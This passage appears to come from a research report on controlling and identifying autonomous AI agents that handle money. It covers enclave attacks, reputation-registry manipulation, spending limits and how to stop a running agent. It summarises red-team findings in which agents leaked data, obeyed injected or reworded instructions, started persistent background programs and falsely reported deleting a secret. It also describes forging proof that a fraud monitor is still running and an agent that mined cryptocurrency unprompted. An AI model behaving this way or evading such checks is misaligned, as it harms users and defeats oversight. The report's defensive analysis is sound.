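In 2025, researchers published three attacks that undermined the hardware these methods depend on. Intel (2025) summarised two of them, WireTap and Battering RAM. In WireTap, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University worked out information held in an Intel enclave's encrypted memory. With Battering RAM, researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham could both read and change protected memory. According to KU Leuven, the equipment cost less than €50. Intel stressed that both attacks require physical access to the machine.

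The third attack, described in *TEE.fail* by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, affected newer hardware. With less than $1,000 of equipment, they extracted the secret keys that Intel's chips use for attestations. They could then forge an attestation for any program, while the attacked machine still appeared fully up to date. They also ran unprotected AI workloads while passing Nvidia's attestation check, and extracted signing keys from an enclave on AMD's latest server chips. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attacker must also control the machine's operating system, but the owner of a rented computer usually already does.

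Chuang and colleagues demonstrated the consequences on working systems by obtaining the master key of Secret, a blockchain that uses enclaves to keep its contracts private. They also defeated the protection of applications built with Phala Network's software for running programs in enclaves. Spore.fun runs its agents on Phala's network, so this kind of attack is directly relevant to agents that are supposed to be beyond anyone's control.

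If the owner of the treasury agent's computer carried out such an attack, they could read the agent's plans and copy its private keys. They could then empty the treasury, so the agent would lose its independence as well as its privacy. They could also forge proof that a fraud classifier was still checking every payment. Privacy, independence and proof of compliance can fail together because they rely on the same chip.

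The risk is greatest in decentralised computing markets, where the computer's owner may be a stranger who can open the machine at leisure. It is much smaller in a guarded data centre, because an outsider would have to get past the security staff. The weakness will probably last, because Intel told the researchers that it could not fix the memory encryption in its current chips with a software update.

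Chuang and colleagues report that some blockchain projects have responded by checking that an enclave is in a known cloud company's data centre, or by approving individual chips. These measures should help, but they bring back some of the dependence on a large company that the projects wanted to avoid. A government that wanted to stop the agent would also know whom to ask for help.

Another option is to use enclaves from several manufacturers. Schnabl and colleagues note that this makes an audit result more trustworthy, because people can choose which attestation to believe, but it also makes secrets less safe, because one broken enclave is enough to leak them. The treasury's members could avoid that problem for the agent's keys by requiring two enclaves of different makes to sign every payment. An attacker who broke only one enclave could still read whatever it was processing, but couldn't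 take the money.

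## Identifying agents and the people answerable for them

An attestation can show which program an agent is running, but not who is responsible for any damage it does. In July 2026 Hugging Face knew that AI agents had broken into its systems, but not whose agents they were. Identifiers might not have helped, because agents that have escaped their operator's restrictions are unlikely to label themselves. Identification works mainly when an agent's owner cooperates or when the agent needs something from a service that requires identification.

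### Designing an identifier

Chan and colleagues describe three choices in designing an agent identifier: which of the agent's outputs carry it, who can see it, and how precisely it points to one agent.

The format of an agent's identifier depends on the output it labels. A request to another company's software can carry the identifier as an extra line of text, much as web browsers already identify themselves. An image needs a watermark, a hidden pattern that a determined user may be able to remove. Designers can label only the outputs that matter most, such as purchases, or requests for computing power above a certain amount.

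When a company's hosted agent pays a supplier, either the bank alone or both the bank and the supplier might see the agent's identifier. The bank needs it to investigate fraud, while the supplier may only need to know that software placed the order. Chan and colleagues add that other agents may also need to see identifiers for anyone to detect problems between agents.

People who want to know whether they are talking to a human need only a label showing that an AI agent is involved. Investigating a particular payment requires a unique identifier, which must be hard to copy so that a fraudster can't attach a reputable agent's identifier to their own requests. An agent can prevent this by signing each request with a private key, and an enclave can attest that the key belongs to a particular program.

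A unique identifier can also point to an agent card, a file of further information about the agent. Chan and colleagues suggest including three kinds of information. The first is about the underlying system, such as safety test results and past incidents. The second is about this particular copy of the agent, including its goal, tools and permissions, how long it will run, and whether a person or another agent started it. The third identifies the people and companies involved, such as the user, the developers and the owner of the computer. A regulator that received complaints about an agent running financial scams could look up its card and ask the operator to investigate or shut the agent down.

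A complete card would reveal a great deal. Chan and colleagues suggest that it could list every human the agent has interacted with, which for the private assistant would amount to its user's contact list. They recommend asking for more detail only for riskier activities.

A card is also only as reliable as whoever filled it in. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) argues that an identity should go beyond a name or a wallet address and link the operator, the software version, the agent's authority over a wallet, its permitted tasks and evidence of its past behaviour. An attestation could confirm the software version, but somebody would have to check the operator's identity in the ordinary way.

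### How much to reveal about the owner

Suppose an agent takes a $5,000 deposit for goods that never arrive. The buyer's options depend on what the agent's identifier reveals about its owner.

If the identifier includes the owner's legal name, the buyer can sue, and investigators can look for complaints about the same person elsewhere. But everyone else can also see whose agent it is. A stalker could follow someone's purchases, and a hostile government could find out whose agent has been collecting banned documents. Dishonest owners could still hide behind a company set up for the purpose.

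A pseudonym can keep the owner's identity private until something goes wrong. A registrar checks the owner's identity documents, issues a pseudonym, and encrypts the real name so that only an independent adjudicator can decrypt it. The defrauded buyer would take the evidence to the adjudicator, who would release the name if the case was strong enough. Chan and colleagues suggest the same safeguard for activity logs.

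An owner who uses the same pseudonym everywhere is easier to recognise, because services can combine what they know. Using a different pseudonym for each service avoids this, but investigators then need the adjudicator's help even to discover that the same owner is behind two frauds. The adjudicator is also an attractive target for hackers and for governments that want names without giving good reasons.

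The most private option reveals only that a person is involved. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a digital credential that lets people show online services they are human without disclosing anything else. An issuer, such as a government that already gives people tax numbers, gives each person at most one. The holder's device uses a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that it has a valid credential, and receives a pseudonym that works only on that site. The site can detect when someone reuses a credential to open a second account, but it can't tell who the holder is or what they do on other sites, even if it pools its records with the issuer's.

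Adler and colleagues mainly want to help people show that they are not AI, but a service could also require a credential from the person who sends an agent. It might allow five agents per credential, which would stop one person from sending 10,000. If one of the five cheated a customer, the service could bar the person who sent it from returning with the same credential.

The buyer still wouldn't get the $5,000 back, because nobody could identify the owner. The credential also can't show that its holder still controls the agent, or that they didn't lend it to somebody else. Adler and colleagues favour several issuers so that no single one becomes too powerful, but a person who obtained credentials from three issuers could come back twice after being barred.

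| What the identifier reveals | What an investigator can do after harm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's legal name | Contact or sue the owner, and look for other complaints | Anyone can track what the owner's agents do |
| Pseudonym that an adjudicator can unlock | Ask for the name, with evidence | Somebody could hack or coerce the adjudicator |
| Only that a person is involved | Have the service bar that person | No compensation, and no warning to other services |

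Barring the owner is probably enough for an agent that posts spam on a forum. For an agent that handles other people's money, the pseudonym with an adjudicator seems the best default, since victims need somebody to claim compensation from.

### Registries that nobody owns

A conventional registrar is a central party that can refuse an applicant or delete an entry. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed replacing it with smart contracts. The standard is meant to let agents from different organisations find and judge one another without an existing relationship. Checks would be stricter for high-stakes tasks, such as diagnosing a disease, than for low-stakes ones, such as ordering a pizza.

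ERC-8004 has three registries, and its first version went live on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, describe how they work:

- The identity registry gives each agent a number and a transferable token, which points to a file listing the agent's services. Whoever holds the token owns the identity.
- The reputation registry lets clients publish a score for an agent, with tags for what the score measures.
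- The validation registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, such as repeating a job or verifying an enclave's attestation.

The third would be the most useful for safety, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version on the main networks by 13 May. The identity registry records the owner as a blockchain address, which anyone can create. It therefore helps people recognise an agent they have dealt with before, but not identify whom to sue.

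Hu and Rong group ERC-8004 with proposals called "Know Your Agent", which treat an agent's identity and reputation as basic tools for governing it. The name recalls the "know your customer" rules that require banks to check who their clients are. An agent registry would need a similar check on owners to be as useful to investigators, but a smart contract cannot inspect identity documents.

Registration has been popular. Xiong and colleagues counted 173,473 registrations on three blockchains by mid-May, and *The Web4 Agent Economy* (2026) counted 386,665 across 26. An updated version of *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) found 530,266 on 16 blockchains by 1 September. At the end of November, a live counter on *rating changes*, a page from the analytics company ASPERN, showed 2,358,039, more than four times the September figure, though the two counts may not cover the same things.

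Most of these entries don't appear to be working agents. Xiong and colleagues found a valid file and at least one declared service for 3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base. More than half of the Ethereum entries pointed to no file. ASPERN tried to contact 2,088 computers that were supposed to host agents, and 279 responded successfully.

The account that registers an agent is not always the one that runs it. An account associated with the Nookplot platform received 6,975 identities on Base and transferred nearly all of them to other addresses, so an investigator who stopped at the first account would identify the wrong party.

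### What a reputation is worth when identities are cheap

ERC-8004's built-in summary of an agent's reputation is a simple average of its scores, though it lets the person asking choose whose scores to include. Suppose a supplier's agent has 10 ratings that average 80, and wants to reach 90. The standard doesn't limit scores to 100, so one fake rating is enough:

(11 × 90) − (10 × 80) = 190

A limit of 100 would help only a little. Xiong and colleagues give the number of perfect ratings an agent would then need:

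*k* = *n*(*t* − *m*) ÷ (100 − *t*)

where *n* is the number of existing ratings, *m* is their average and *t* is the target. For the supplier's agent, *k* is 10 × 10 ÷ 10, or 10 ratings. At the median price of $0.0027 per rating on Base, they would cost less than three cents. The median agent that Xiong and colleagues studied needed just one.

The same trick can ruin a competitor's average rating. The most-rated agent in their data averaged 99.9 across 1,552 ratings, and a single score of about −155,000 would have brought that average down to zero.

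The contract stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can get round this by using another wallet. On all three blockchains, at least 98.7% of ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had paid the agent or given it a task. Xiong and colleagues traced where reviewers' wallets got their first funds, and flagged 73.5% of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2% on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6% on Base as probably coordinated. Two honest reviewers might have used the same exchange, so a shared source of funds doesn't prove collusion. But the largest groups also worked through long lists of agents, giving similar scores with the same tags. Without the flagged reviews, 86.8% of rated agents on Base would have no rating.

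Later counts suggest that the problem has continued. *Web3 x AI Agents* found that all 505,567 ratings submitted by September came from 21,872 addresses, and that one address had written every rating on the Gnosis blockchain. ASPERN found that ten addresses had written 34% of the 911,582 ratings it had read.

Even honest ratings deter cheating only if a bad one costs the agent something. An owner who cares only about money will cheat when

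gain from cheating > cost of a new identity + profit lost while rebuilding a reputation

If an owner can gain a $5,000 deposit by cheating, and a new identity with a hundred good reviews costs less than a dollar, the owner has a strong incentive to take the money and start again. Honest newcomers suffer too, because careful buyers have to treat every new agent as a possible cheat. Owners can also sell an agent's identity token, so a fraudster could buy a good record that somebody else earned.

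Xiong and colleagues recommend using the median rating instead of the average, requiring evidence of a real payment for each rating, and limiting the influence of each person rather than each address. They would also make influence more expensive, for example by requiring deposits that dishonest reviewers forfeit. Proof of payment would not be enough, because an owner could pay their own agent from a second wallet and lose only the transaction fee. Under De Rossi and colleagues' 2025 draft, an agent authorised each client's feedback when it accepted a job. This would have stopped strangers from leaving malicious feedback, but an owner could still have used fake clients.

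A personhood credential could limit each person to one rating per agent. It would also make it harder to start again under a new name, while keeping the owner anonymous. Until the registries have something like it, the treasury agent should ignore a supplier's overall score and count only ratings from reviewers its members already know.

### Services and hosts as checkpoints

An agent without an operator still needs services from companies that can ask who is responsible for it. Chan and colleagues suggest that a bank could refuse agents that lack an identifier from a trusted source. The identifier could also confirm what the agent is allowed to do, such as make payments.

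Some agents would avoid the check by using the bank's website as a human would. Chan and colleagues suggested in 2024 that services might develop better tests for telling software from people, but Adler and colleagues warned the same year that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use for this, were inadequate against sophisticated AI. A bank could demand proof of a person's identity for high-risk actions, although agents might forge or steal the documents. Many honest users would still accept a label in return for a connection designed for agents, which is usually faster and more reliable than clicking through web pages.

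Companies that rent out computers are another possible checkpoint. They can notice customers who use enough computing power to run thousands of agents, and ask them for proof that the agents carry identifiers. This wouldn't catch the private assistant, which runs at home. If a customer's program runs in an enclave, the host can't tell whether it is an agent, but the host could refuse to start it without an attestation that the software labels its requests. A decentralised computing market could include that rule in its smart contracts, but agents could avoid the rule by moving to a market without it.

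The treasury agent depends on an email provider, a data service and the issuer of its stablecoin, and any of them could refuse to serve it until someone registers as answerable for it. One of the members might agree to register, but a sensible member would first want a way to pause payments, since they would otherwise be responsible for an agent they couldn't control. The registration requirement could therefore lead to a safer design.

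### Surveillance and market power

A company that decides which agents may use a service also learns a great deal about their owners. Chan and colleagues point out that a few companies provide most rented computing, so monitoring those companies' customers would come close to monitoring much of society. Attackers could also steal the information if the companies protected it poorly.

The checkpoints could strengthen the largest AI companies too. If banks and shops accepted only agents from approved operators, people would have to use those operators even if they kept excessive logs or didn't support the user's language. With more people relying on a few operators, a fault in one of them could do more damage. Other industries also see a chance to make money from identifying agents. CircleID's *Every Agent Needs a Name* describes competing proposals to base agents' identities on domain names,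 and notes the commercial interests of the companies that sell them.

Chan and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce these dangers, including free certification with open-source software, so that people who run their own agents can obtain an identifier without going through a large operator. They base this idea on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit organisation that automatically issues free security certificates to websites. Free certification would deal well with the problem of market power. But a certificate that anyone can get automatically doesn't show that the owner is honest or easy to find, and free identifiers would have the same weakness as ERC-8004's cheap ones. Certification could include an identity check and still be free if a charity or a government paid for it.

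Another option is to require identifiers only for risky services, such as laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, or only for businesses above a certain size. This protects privacy best, because most people's agents would not need to identify themselves. Payments are hard to classify because they are an everyday activity and also the means of most fraud. A threshold would help by letting an agent buy groceries anonymously but not transfer $50,000.

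The law could also let unlabelled agents use services but treat their owners more harshly if something went wrong. Chan and colleagues compare this to US health privacy law, where following recognised standards can reduce a company's fines. This approach would leave people free to refuse an identifier for good reasons. It would influence a company with assets and a reputation to protect, but would do little to deter an anonymous owner nobody could find.

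A reasonable system might therefore combine these approaches, with free pseudonymous identifiers for anyone who wants one, compulsory ones for large payments and dangerous materials, and liability for everything else. A government could still abuse this system by gradually extending the list of dangerous services.

### Why responsibility thins out

Suppose the treasury agent starts selling worthless tokens to strangers, and a buyer wants compensation. Hu and Rong examine the layers beneath such an agent and find that the people at each one can plausibly deny responsibility.

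Most of the people involved couldn't see what the agent was doing. The blockchain's validators could see its transactions, but they only had to check that the transactions followed the rules, and all of them did. The agent made the decision, but the buyer can't sue it because it isn't a legal person.

Hu and Rong relate this to the "problem of many hands", the political theorist Dennis Thompson's term for harm that many people contribute to but for which none meets the usual conditions for blame. Thompson was writing about organisations, where an investigator can at least follow the chain of command. The companies whose services a decentralised agent runs on have no common boss and may not know of one another.

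Some of these excuses are better than others. The cable company has a good one. Hu and Rong compare it to a highway authority, which isn't responsible for where drivers go. The computer's owner chose to rent a machine to a stranger without being able to check what it would be used for, and could at least have asked for the stranger's name. The members have the weakest excuse, because they decided to launch an agent that could spend money and to give nobody the power to stop it. Hu and Rong mention "moral entanglement", the idea that people can be responsible for what an agent later does even if they don't control it day to day. This seems to fit the members well.

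### Four failures of ordinary law

Hu and Rong also summarise earlier work with a third researcher, Tay, which lists four reasons why ordinary law may fail to govern decentralised agents:

- **Territory:** the agent operates across borders, so no country's laws fully apply to it.
- **Technology:** its design resists outside control.
- **Enforcement:** punishing the people who launched the agent may not stop it.
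- **Accountability:** the agent can't have legal duties, because it isn't a person.

Some of these claims have already been tested with cryptocurrency. Bitcoin Fog was a mixer, a service that obscures who sent cryptocurrency to whom. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*, a US appeals court upheld the conviction of its operator, Roman Sterlingov. The court found that prosecutors had adequately connected his conduct to Washington, D.C., where he was tried, and that the forensic evidence linking him to the service was reliable enough.

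The case suggests that territory is a less serious problem than it sounds. An online service can operate across borders, but the person who runs it has to live in some country, and a court may accept that a crime committed online took place within its jurisdiction. The case also shows that investigators can sometimes identify an operator who never registered with anyone, but this takes a lot of work, and they are unlikely to do it for every missing $5,000 deposit.

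The Bitcoin Fog case is a weaker guide to agents that nobody runs, because Sterlingov operated the service. The treasury's members might say that they only launched a program, which later did something they hadn't intended. A court would have to decide how much they should have foreseen. It could do so even though the agent isn't a legal person, since courts already hold owners liable for harm done by their dogs.

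The failures of technology and enforcement are harder to overcome. A court could order the members to compensate the people who bought the worthless tokens, and could fine or imprison anyone who had intended the fraud. But if none of the members can pause the agent, ordering them to stop it would achieve nothing, and the agent could keep selling tokens during the trial.

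## Limiting what an agent can do before it acts

No court can make the treasury's members use a power they gave up, but they could have limited the agent's spending before launching it. A limit set in advance works without anyone reading the agent's data or being awake when something goes wrong, so it matters more when monitoring and intervention are weaker. A company that watches its hosted agent all day can set a high limit because its staff can step in. The treasury's members need a much lower one because they can't see why their agent pays anyone and may be unable to stop it.

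Marino and Juels mention two losses that simple limits could have prevented. An agent called Lobstar Wilde tried to tip someone about $100 in cryptocurrency but sent tokens worth $450,000. Another agent, AIxbt, sent $100,000 to an attacker who had fed it malicious commands. A limit of $5,000 an hour on each agent's wallet would have blocked both payments.

### Where to enforce a limit

Putting a spending limit in the model's instructions is the easiest way to set one, but also the weakest. *Agent Contracts* (2026) calls this soft enforcement, because a model may exceed its budget even when told the limit. Allen and colleagues expect model-level safeguards to prove inadequate as agents gain autonomy, and recommend defences in the surrounding system.

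A separate program on the agent's device, like the one that could check the private assistant's actions, can stop the agent when it reaches the limit. However, anyone who controls the device can change the program, and that may include the agent if it has administrator rights.

A wallet's smart contract is harder to get around, because the blockchain will not carry out a payment that breaks the contract's rules. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agents' payments on blockchains, describes contracts that let the agent use only certain functions, token allowances that let it spend up to a fixed amount, and smart-contract wallets that check each request before carrying it out.

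Outside services can enforce limits too. A bank can cap card payments, and an email provider can cap the number of messages sent in a day. The service, or anyone with the right customer login, can change these limits, so the agent should not have that login. Each service's limits cover only what passes through that service.

Nothing outside its enclave limits the treasury agent as first described, because the agent holds the private keys to the whole fund. Algithami (2026), in *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains*, contrasts such keys with the restricted, revocable passwords that most online services issue to software. To impose a limit, the members would need to move the money into a smart-contract wallet and give the agent a key that can only request payments within the wallet's rules.

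*Agent-to-Agent Finance* recommends putting hard limits as close to the wallet as possible and leaving matters of judgement to systems elsewhere. A contract can easily check that a supplier is on a list, but not that the supplier is a sensible choice.

### The main kinds of limit

The table shows where the treasury agent and the private assistant could have each kind of limit. The treasury's members can change their wallet's rules only if they wrote that power into its code.

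| Limit | Treasury agent | Private assistant | Who can change it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Wallet's smart contract | Bank | Members; the bank or the user |
| Permitted recipients | Wallet's smart contract | Bank's list of payees | Members; the bank or the user |
| Permitted tools | Program in the enclave, separate from the model | Program on the user's computer | Whoever can approve new enclave code; the user |
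| Time lock | Wallet's smart contract | Bank, if it delays payments to new payees | Members; the bank |
| Human co-signature | Wallet's smart contract | Bank's app on a separate phone | Members; the bank or the user |
| Isolation | Separate wallet for most of the money | Separate email login and a bank account without the user's savings | Members; the user |

A list of permitted recipients would stop an agent from paying most forged invoices, because the fraudster's account wouldn't be on it. It fails if the fraudster can get onto the list, or if somebody takes over an approved supplier's account. A list of permitted tools limits other kinds of harm. An agent that only pays invoices needs to read email, but not to delete messages or install software.

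A co-signature requires a person to approve payments above a threshold. If nobody responds, the payment does not go through. The threshold should apply to running totals as well as single payments. Otherwise, an agent with a $1,000 threshold could send $20,000 to the same account in 21 payments of less than $1,000 each. People may also approve requests without reading them, and Marino and Juels want researchers to study how agents might deceive people into doing so.

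Combining limits can create gaps. *AESP* (2026), a proposed payment system for agents, checks each payment against a maximum amount, permitted hours, approved addresses, and rolling daily, weekly and monthly budgets. An agent can have several policies, and a payment goes through if any one of them allows it. A generous emergency policy could allow payments that a strict everyday policy would block, unless the emergency policy applied only at certain times or to certain suppliers.

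Designers also have to decide how easily people can change a limit. A spending cap that nobody can change may become too low when the treasury's suppliers raise their prices, but if members can raise it instantly, an attacker needs only to trick or hack them. *AESP* requires human authorisation, which can include a biometric check, for any change that gives an agent more freedom. The treasury's wallet could also delay such changes by a day while letting members tighten limits immediately.

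### The most the treasury could lose

Suppose the treasury's wallet lets the agent spend $5,000 an hour. The members take six hours to detect misconduct and another four to stop the payments. The most they can lose is:

$5,000 × (6 + 4) = $50,000

That is 5% of the $1 million fund. In general:

maximum loss = hourly cap × (hours to detect + hours to respond) + any single large payment allowed outside the cap

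If the wallet also allowed one insurance payment of $30,000 outside the cap, the maximum would rise to $80,000. The maximum also depends on how the contract counts hours. If the allowance resets on the hour, an agent that starts misbehaving at 12.59 can spend in 11 different clock hours before the members stop it at 22.59, for a total of $55,000 without the insurance payment. A cap on spending over the previous 60 minutes avoids this.

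The formula depends on the longest plausible delay, not the usual one. If the misconduct began on a Friday evening and nobody noticed for 60 hours, the members could lose $320,000. If they had no way to stop the agent, an hourly cap would slow its spending without limiting the total, and it could spend the entire fund in 200 hours, or just over eight days.

Isolation does limit the total loss. The members could keep $50,000 in the agent's wallet and the other $950,000 in one that the agent can't use. They would then lose no more than $50,000 even if nobody noticed the fraud, as long as they didn't refill the wallet automatically. But somebody has to top up the wallet, so the agent would stop paying suppliers if the members lost interest.

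### Time locks and hidden payments

A time lock could prevent the loss altogether. Suppose the wallet holds each payment for 12 hours after the agent announces it, and members can cancel it during that time. If they need six hours to notice a bad payment and four to respond, they can cancel it with two hours to spare. The lock has to last longer than detection and response combined. With an eight-hour lock, bad payments announced in the first two hours would go through before members could cancel them.

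This works only if someone can see pending payments. If the members hide them to protect suppliers' privacy, nobody will notice the fraud until the money has gone. The time lock will then only delay the loss, and the members could again lose $50,000. They could instead encrypt the pending payments and give the key to a few watchers, who could still object while the payments stayed hidden from the public.

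Public notice can also cost the agent money when it trades. As Algithami explains, anyone can see ordinary blockchain transactions before they take effect, and traders profit by placing their own orders around them. They usually have only seconds to do this, but a public time lock would give them 12 hours to buy whatever the agent was about to buy and resell it at a higher price.

Honest suppliers may not want to wait 12 hours either. The members could let the agent pay approved suppliers immediately and apply the time lock only when it adds a new supplier. The watchers would then have far fewer announcements to read, and the hourly cap would still limit the damage if an approved supplier turned out to be dishonest.

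### How limits perform against attacks

In *Proof-Gated Signing*, Ghosh (2026) compared several kinds of limits on agents in a simulated blockchain, using 140 harmful scenarios and 120 harmless ones. A fixed list of permitted contracts, functions and recipients blocked 71% of the attacks but also 17% of the harmless activity. An AI reviewer that saw the agent's task and the proposed transaction blocked 58% of the attacks in a smaller set of 60.

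Many of the attacks exploited the gap between checking a transaction and carrying it out. In one, the agent arranged to sell a token whose owner charged a 1% fee on transfers, and the owner raised the fee to between 30% and 90% before the sale went through. Ghosh's own system deals with this in three steps:

1. It simulates the transaction and calculates its effect on the wallet.
2. It works out minimum results, such as how much money the wallet must receive, and proves that any outcome meeting them would comply with the owner's policy.
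3. The wallet carries out the transaction and checks the results in a single operation, which cancels everything if any result falls short.

This system prevented 94% of the attacks and allowed 97.5% of the harmless activity. Attackers gained nothing in the 50 scenarios where conditions changed after the check, whereas simulating the transaction without the final check missed all 50. Simulations could also mislead the AI reviewer. Of five attacks that used a contract the attacker could alter, the reviewer stopped three without a simulation, but none when it had also seen a simulation from before the alteration.

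The attacks that beat Ghosh's system were slow drains, in which the agent made 20 to 30 trades that each lost about 1.8%. The policy allowed losses of up to 3% per trade, so each trade passed. A budget of $5,000 per session kept the attacker's gains below $4,760, compared with up to $10,800 without it. An attacker could try again in the next session, so a budget should also cover a longer period. In a trial of 200 harmless transactions, the budget also blocked nine because ordinary trading costs had used it up.

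Ghosh designed both the attacks and the defence, so these percentages do not predict how well the system would work against real criminals. They are better evidence of which limits stop which attacks. The system also assumes the agent cannot sign transactions itself, and it would offer no protection if the agent kept its own unrestricted key.

### What agents did with broad access

*Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes a February 2026 experiment that shows what can happen when agents have few limits. The team set up six agents with OpenClaw, using the models Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. The agents had long-term memory and used email and the messaging service Discord. They had no restrictions on their tools and could run any command on their machines, in some cases with administrator's rights. They could also rewrite their own instructions. Over two weeks, 20 AI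 researchers tried to make them misbehave.

The table pairs some of the results with limits that would probably have prevented or reduced the harm. Shapira and colleagues did not rerun the attacks with these limits in place, so the pairing is a judgement.

| What happened | Limit that would have mattered |
|---|---|
| An agent gave someone other than its owner a list of 124 emails and the text of nine | Let only the owner's verified account request email |
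| A researcher copied the owner's display name in a new private chat and had the agent delete its memory and instructions | Check the account's permanent ID, and make the instructions read-only |
| An agent started two background programs with no end date | Shut down background programs after a set time |
| Just ten emails with attachments of about 10 MB put an email server out of action | Cap the size and number of attachments |
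| An agent sent a defamatory message to its whole mailing list | Require the owner's approval for mass emails |

The agents also resisted some attacks. One rejected more than 14 variations of fake system commands and hidden instructions, and refused to forge an email's sender. But this resistance could depend on how a request was worded. In another test, a researcher persuaded an agent to follow a "constitution" that the researcher could edit, then added harmful instructions to it. The agent refused about half the time, but eventually complied in every case as the researcher kept rewording the instructions. Rewording them would not have changed a limit enforced outside the model.

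Some failures would have been harder to prevent with a simple limit. One agent refused to reveal a Social Security number, but disclosed it when somebody asked for the full email containing it. A rule against sending any nine-digit number might have blocked the number, but not a private medical detail in the same message. Another agent disabled its email program to protect a secret and reported that it had deleted the secret, although it was still in the mailbox on the provider's server.

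The researchers did limit the agents in one useful way by running each on its own virtual machine, so the agents had no access to files on anyone's personal computer. But they ignored OpenClaw's security advice against letting untrusted people communicate with an agent directly. The experiment therefore shows what broad access makes possible but doesn't measure how often properly configured agents fail.

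### Deposits that misbehaviour forfeits

Some decentralised designs try to discourage misconduct with financial penalties. In Olas' *Threat model*, several operators each run at least one copy of an agent and lock up a deposit for each copy. If a copy departs from the agreed code, the others can send the blockchain a fraud proof, and its operator loses some or all of the deposit. The system typically still works if up to a third of the copies are malicious. Olas also gives the agent an owner who can shut it down, and assumes that this owner is honest.

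This can deter an operator from tampering with an agent, but if every copy accepts the same forged invoice, they will all approve the payment. A smart contract can compare the copies' outputs but cannot detect the forgery.

The deposit also has to be large enough. For an operator who would keep the stolen money even if caught, it deters theft only if:

deposit × chance of proving the theft > gain from the theft

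*AgentCity* (2026), a proposed system for governing groups of agents, assumes minimum detection rates of 33% when agents repeat one another's work, 20% when humans check it, and zero when software only compares hashes. To deter an operator who could steal $50,000, a deposit would have to exceed about $152,000 in the first case and $250,000 in the second. No deposit is large enough if there is no chance of proving the theft. Few honest operators would lock up $250,000 to run an agent that pays invoices, but a deposit of $10,000 would neither deter the theft nor cover the loss.

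An agent's operator could also escape a penalty by withdrawing the deposit before anyone discovers the harm. *Too Late to Slash* (2026) analyses a similar attack, in which a large group of validators sign conflicting versions of a blockchain's record, then keep the evidence out of the blockchain until they have withdrawn their deposits. The result is theoretical and concerns validators, not agents. To prevent early withdrawal by an agent's operator, the contract should hold the deposit for some time after the agent's last action.

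### When a blockchain's participants refuse transactions

The people who maintain a blockchain can refuse to process an agent's payments. The best evidence on how well this works comes from Tornado Cash, a mixer made up of smart contracts on Ethereum. The US government sanctioned it in August 2022, partly because North Korean hackers had used it to launder stolen funds. Nobody could switch it off, but the companies and individuals who assemble Ethereum's transactions into blocks could leave out any that involved its contracts.

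In *Blockchain Censorship*, Wahrstätter, Ernstberger and colleagues (2023) found that participants who excluded sanctioned transactions made at least 46% of blocks over two months. The share of Ethereum blocks that complied with the sanctions reached about 80% in November 2022 before falling to 27%, according to The Block's *Ethereum's OFAC-compliant blocks fall to 27%*.

The average wait for a Tornado Cash transaction rose from 15.8 seconds in August 2022 to 29.3 seconds in November. Even that increase was not entirely due to the refusals, because Ethereum changed how it produced blocks in the same period and other transactions slowed down too.

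The delay was short because a transaction needs only one willing block producer. Ethereum adds a block about every 12 seconds, so if each producer decides independently, the average wait is roughly:

12 seconds ÷ share of blocks whose producers accept the transaction

If 80% of blocks exclude the transaction, it waits about a minute. Even if 99% exclude it, it waits only 20 minutes, much less than the four hours the treasury's members need to respond. Blocking it reliably takes direct censorship, in which validators may reject other people's blocks that contain it. Wahrstätter and colleagues prove that a blockchain like Ethereum cannot guarantee to include a transaction if more than half of its validators directly censor it.

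The sanctions reduced the use of Tornado Cash. *Evasion Under Blockchain Sanctions* (Liu, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) covers all 957 days they were in force and reports that deposits fell by 71% compared with a similar period beforehand. But about $2 billion still passed through the service, and attackers used it in 78% of 60 security incidents on Ethereum. Three of the 11 leading block producers refused to deal directly with Tornado Cash. They still processed payments from accounts that had received money from it, roughly in proportion to their share of all blocks, so a user could avoid the refusal by moving the money once.

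*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) reports that activity recovered only partly after the US lifted the sanctions in March 2025. The most likely explanation is that the sanctions discouraged law-abiding users much more than thieves. Such sanctions would probably do little to discourage an agent that nobody is responsible for.

### Testing before an irreversible release

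If nobody can change an agent after release, its designers have to find faults beforehand, so testing matters much more than it does for an agent that an operator can correct later. Marino and Juels recommend testing agents before giving them access to cryptocurrency, to see whether they create fraudulent contracts, conceal their transactions or trade on illegal markets. They also want developers to test every agent to see whether it can learn to use cryptocurrency without being given access. They cite an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that opened hidden network connections and began mining cryptocurrency, although nobody had told it to.

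Tests can miss rare faults. If an agent makes 1,000 test payments without an error, its true error rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. At 100 payments a week, that would mean about 16 bad payments a year. An operator could investigate after the first one, but an agent that nobody can correct might make all 16. Real attackers will also try things that the testers didn't think of.

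The limits need testing as well, because a mistake in an unchangeable wallet is permanent. An early version of Ghosh's system counted the amount an agent sent to a supplier, not the amount the supplier received, so an attacker who controlled the token could divert part of the payment as a fee without the system recording a loss. An independent audit found the flaw, and Ghosh added a check on the amount received. All ten attacks of this kind succeeded without that check.

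Designers can also release an agent in stages. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) proposes giving agents larger budgets as they pass robustness tests, though it leaves open how to enforce the budgets. The treasury's members could start with $10,000 in the agent's wallet and keep the power to change its code for several months. They would see how it handled real invoices and fraudsters while risking only 1% of the fund, and could fix problems before deciding whether to give up that power.

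## Stopping an agent that is already running

A spending limit slows the losses a misbehaving agent causes but doesn't end them, so somebody may still have to stop the agent. Stopping it could require the treasury's members to do more than get one computer turned off.

### What a stop has to reach

Suppose the treasury agent is paying a fraudster. To stop it completely, the members have to deal with:

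- every running copy, including any backup that takes over when the main one goes quiet
- every sub-agent it has started
- the keys and passwords that the copies use
- anything that could restart it, such as software that relaunches crashed programs, or a person with a saved copy

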